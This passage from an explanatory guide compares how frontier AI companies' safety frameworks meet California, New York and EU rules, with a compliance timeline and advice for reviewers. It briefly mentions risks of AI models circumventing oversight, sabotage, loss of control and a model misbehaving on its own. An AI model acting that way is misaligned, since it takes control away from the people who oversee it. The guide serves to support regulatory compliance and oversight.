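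Each annex should specify exactly when it applies. If the EU annex covers "models we sell in Europe", staff may not notice that a partner in Texas has put the model into software it sells in Spain. The EU annex should apply from the day the company notifies the Commission, or from the first planned access in the EU if that is earlier. The document should also identify the text that serves as the state framework, and specify that the stricter rule applies wherever the core and an annex conflict.

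**Separate documents** can mean one for each law, or a legal framework alongside a more ambitious voluntary policy. Writing one for each law fits the wording of each statute closely, but the documents soon become inconsistent. An engineer who finds forged logs would have to compare several definitions of an incident before knowing whom to call.

A separate voluntary policy is easier to justify, because a company can set demanding goals there without facing a penalty each time it misses one. But a company could breach the states' rule against misleading statements by posting a policy that describes a test it has already abandoned, even though the policy isn't its legal framework. Honestly stating an intention and later abandoning it is much safer.

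The common core is the best choice for most large developers. Cooley also considers a harmonised approach to the two state laws feasible if the developer accounts for their differences. A developer below the revenue threshold that sells in Europe needs only an EU framework, which it can apply widely without risking a state penalty for breaking it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one framework for legal compliance and a separate voluntary one. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

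The announcement applies the compliance framework to cyber, weapons, sabotage and loss-of-control risks "for our frontier models". That wording does not distinguish between models that customers use and models that only staff use, so it fits state law well. The list of risks omits harmful manipulation, so it would not be enough on its own for the Code.

Anthropic has since announced a more specific limit on internal use. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the use that could most directly speed up development of the next one. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment, and it doesn't appear to restrict other internal work, such as fixing bugs in a product. If Anthropic added the commitment to its compliance framework, using a model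 for capabilities research on day nine would violate state law. The commitment is easier to drop if it remains a voluntary experiment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest example of one public document written for two legal systems. It serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU's Code. It uses "systemic" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. It does not name New York's law, which had not yet taken effect when OpenAI published the document in May 2026.

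The scope clause in OpenAI's document is narrower than the state laws. The processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed "externally, and in some cases internally", and the internal part concerns risks "resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". The tenth state item covers all catastrophic risk from internal use, with circumvention as one example. An employee who used an unreleased model to help make a biological weapon would create such a risk even if the model didn't circumvent any oversight. OpenAI could point in its defence to another passage, which describes approving models for internal use, but the scope clause doesn't specify which internal cases it covers.

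OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* provides some of the missing protection. Announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", which makes the Critical rule more useful for a model that never leaves the company.

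The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has already caused a dispute. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The group argued that the framework required these safeguards because OpenAI was treating the model as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI denied a violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods.

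The complaint was about scope wording, but it concerned which abilities trigger a safeguard, not internal use. The drafters could have avoided it by writing "High cyber capability, whether or not the model also has long-range autonomy", or "only if the model also has long-range autonomy". Since May, a similar complaint would have to begin with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has named as its framework under California law.

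### How Google DeepMind and Meta define internal use

Google DeepMind's policy focuses on models that could speed up AI research. Pistillo quotes two thresholds from version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework (2025). A model reaches the higher one if it could replace any Google team working to make AI more capable, at roughly the same cost. This threshold depends on what the model can do, so it can apply before any customer has access.

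When Google DeepMind announced that version in September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models that reach the research thresholds. "Large-scale" is close to the states' "extensively" and is equally undefined. It might not cover a small team running a very capable research agent. The tenth state item has no minimum scale, so that wording alone would not satisfy it.

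Meta defines internal deployment in version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) as "models that are exclusively available to Meta personnel", again as Pistillo quotes it. An ordinary employee clearly counts as personnel, but it is less clear whether a contractor with a company account does. The definition also stops applying once an outside evaluator gets access, even if Meta's staff keep using the model as before. A framework should therefore treat internal use as something that can continue alongside testing and release.

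A scope sentence that avoids these problems might read, "This framework applies to every frontier model that we train, store, use or make available to anyone else, from the start of pretraining until we delete the weights." The company can then set different safeguards for each stage without leaving any stage out.

### One model through the first half of 2027

Suppose a large developer based in San Francisco, with a research team in New York, approves and starts a 2×10^26 training run on 11 January 2027. It has signed the Code, but this will be its first model in Europe. Before release, only its American staff use the model, and only for internal work.

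| Date | California | New York | EU, including the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January: training starts | Published framework in force | Published framework in force; disclosure statement on file | Two weeks to notify the Commission, so notice is due by 25 January |
| 22 February | Nothing | Nothing | Last day to approve the framework if notice went in on 25 January; AI Office then has it by 1 March |
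| 15 March: internal use | Any review the framework promises, including one before extensive use | Same as California | No Model Report; the developer must judge the risks of use acceptable |
| 1 April: evaluators | Quarterly internal-use summary; no transparency report | First internal-use summary; no transparency report | No Model Report; evaluators' reports go into it later |
| 20 April: ten US partners | Transparency report online | Transparency report online | Nothing, if the partners cannot use or resell the model in the Union |
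| 1 June: EU release | New transparency report only for a substantially modified version | Same as California | Model Report with the AI Office; technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary ready; EU representative already appointed |

If the quarters run from the dates the laws took effect, the two state summaries are due on the day the evaluators arrive. They cover any assessment completed by then. If the company finished its internal-use review on 12 March, the result would go in the April summary, but if it finished on 2 April, after staff had been using the model for more than two weeks, the states might not receive the result until July. The framework should therefore require the review to finish before use begins.

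The developer must first tell the public about the model on 20 April, when it releases the model to partners. The evaluators will have had only 19 days by then, so the developer may have to summarise the extent of their involvement before they finish. It can't postpone the report until they do, but it could start the evaluations earlier or postpone the preview.

The EU deadline depends on the partners' contracts. If one of the ten partners lets its engineers in Madrid log in on 20 April, the model has arguably reached the Union market and the Model Report is due six weeks earlier than planned. The developer could then ask to use the Code's permitted delay, but it would still have to send the AI Office an interim report.

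If the developer adopted a wait like Anthropic's and the model was ready on 15 March, capabilities research would begin on 29 March. Other internal work could still start on 15 March, and the legal dates would not change.

The developer's duties continue after the EU release. The next internal-use summaries are due on 1 July. If the model is still among the developer's most capable in Europe, an updated Model Report is due by 1 December, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. The Code also requires the developer to assess its framework by 1 June 2028, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

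### How frameworks fail, and how to notice

A reviewer should start by testing the framework's scope sentence against each row of the activity table. If the sentence refers only to "deployed" models, it probably leaves out training and storage, as well as internal use unless the company defines "deployed" more broadly than the states do. This check takes a few minutes and would have revealed the gap in OpenAI's internal-use clause.

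Many frameworks also contain commitments too loose to be broken. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, and the company "may" seek expert input and run lighter tests "from time to time". Such wording protects a company from penalties, but it leaves employees and regulators with nothing to check. A reviewer can ask of each commitment what record would prove a breach. If no record could, the company has only described something it may choose to do. From January, New York's Attorney General could argue that a framework made up largely of such options does not describe in detail how the company handles its risks.

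The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's public document has none because the company considers its approach to that risk exploratory. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain them, so the AI Office can tell whether the tiers are missing or just unpublished, but an outside reader can't.

A company could also change its framework just before doing something the old version prohibited. Both states allow 30 days to publish a material change. On a literal reading, a company could amend a testing rule on Monday, release an untested model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, so the Office may notice the change well before the public does. Researchers should save dated copies of each framework and compare every change with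 the models released around the same time.

A company may test one version of a model while its staff use another, perhaps with more tools or fewer refusals than the version in the published results. Transparency reports and system cards usually name the tested version. Companies sometimes also disclose when internal use began, and a reviewer can then compare the dates. Pistillo notes that Anthropic used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, and that this use broadened over time. A framework that requires only one assessment, at the end of training, would miss that period.

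A reviewer can spot late transparency reports by searching the web for partner announcements. If a bank issues a press release on 20 April about its work with a new model and the developer publishes its transparency report on 2 May, the developer has to show that the bank was mainly evaluating the model.

The organisation chart also matters, because even a well-designed review may have little chance of stopping a release if the same executive sets the launch date and signs the risk assessment. One way to meet the Code's governance commitment is to make at least one senior executive, who does not also run research or product development, responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management.

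Officials and auditors with access to internal records can check compliance most directly by picking one model, finding the first day staff outside the training team used it, and asking for the decision that the framework required before that day. The decision record should identify the version, the tests, who approved the use and when. If the approval came after the first day of use, the company broke its framework, whatever the tests found.
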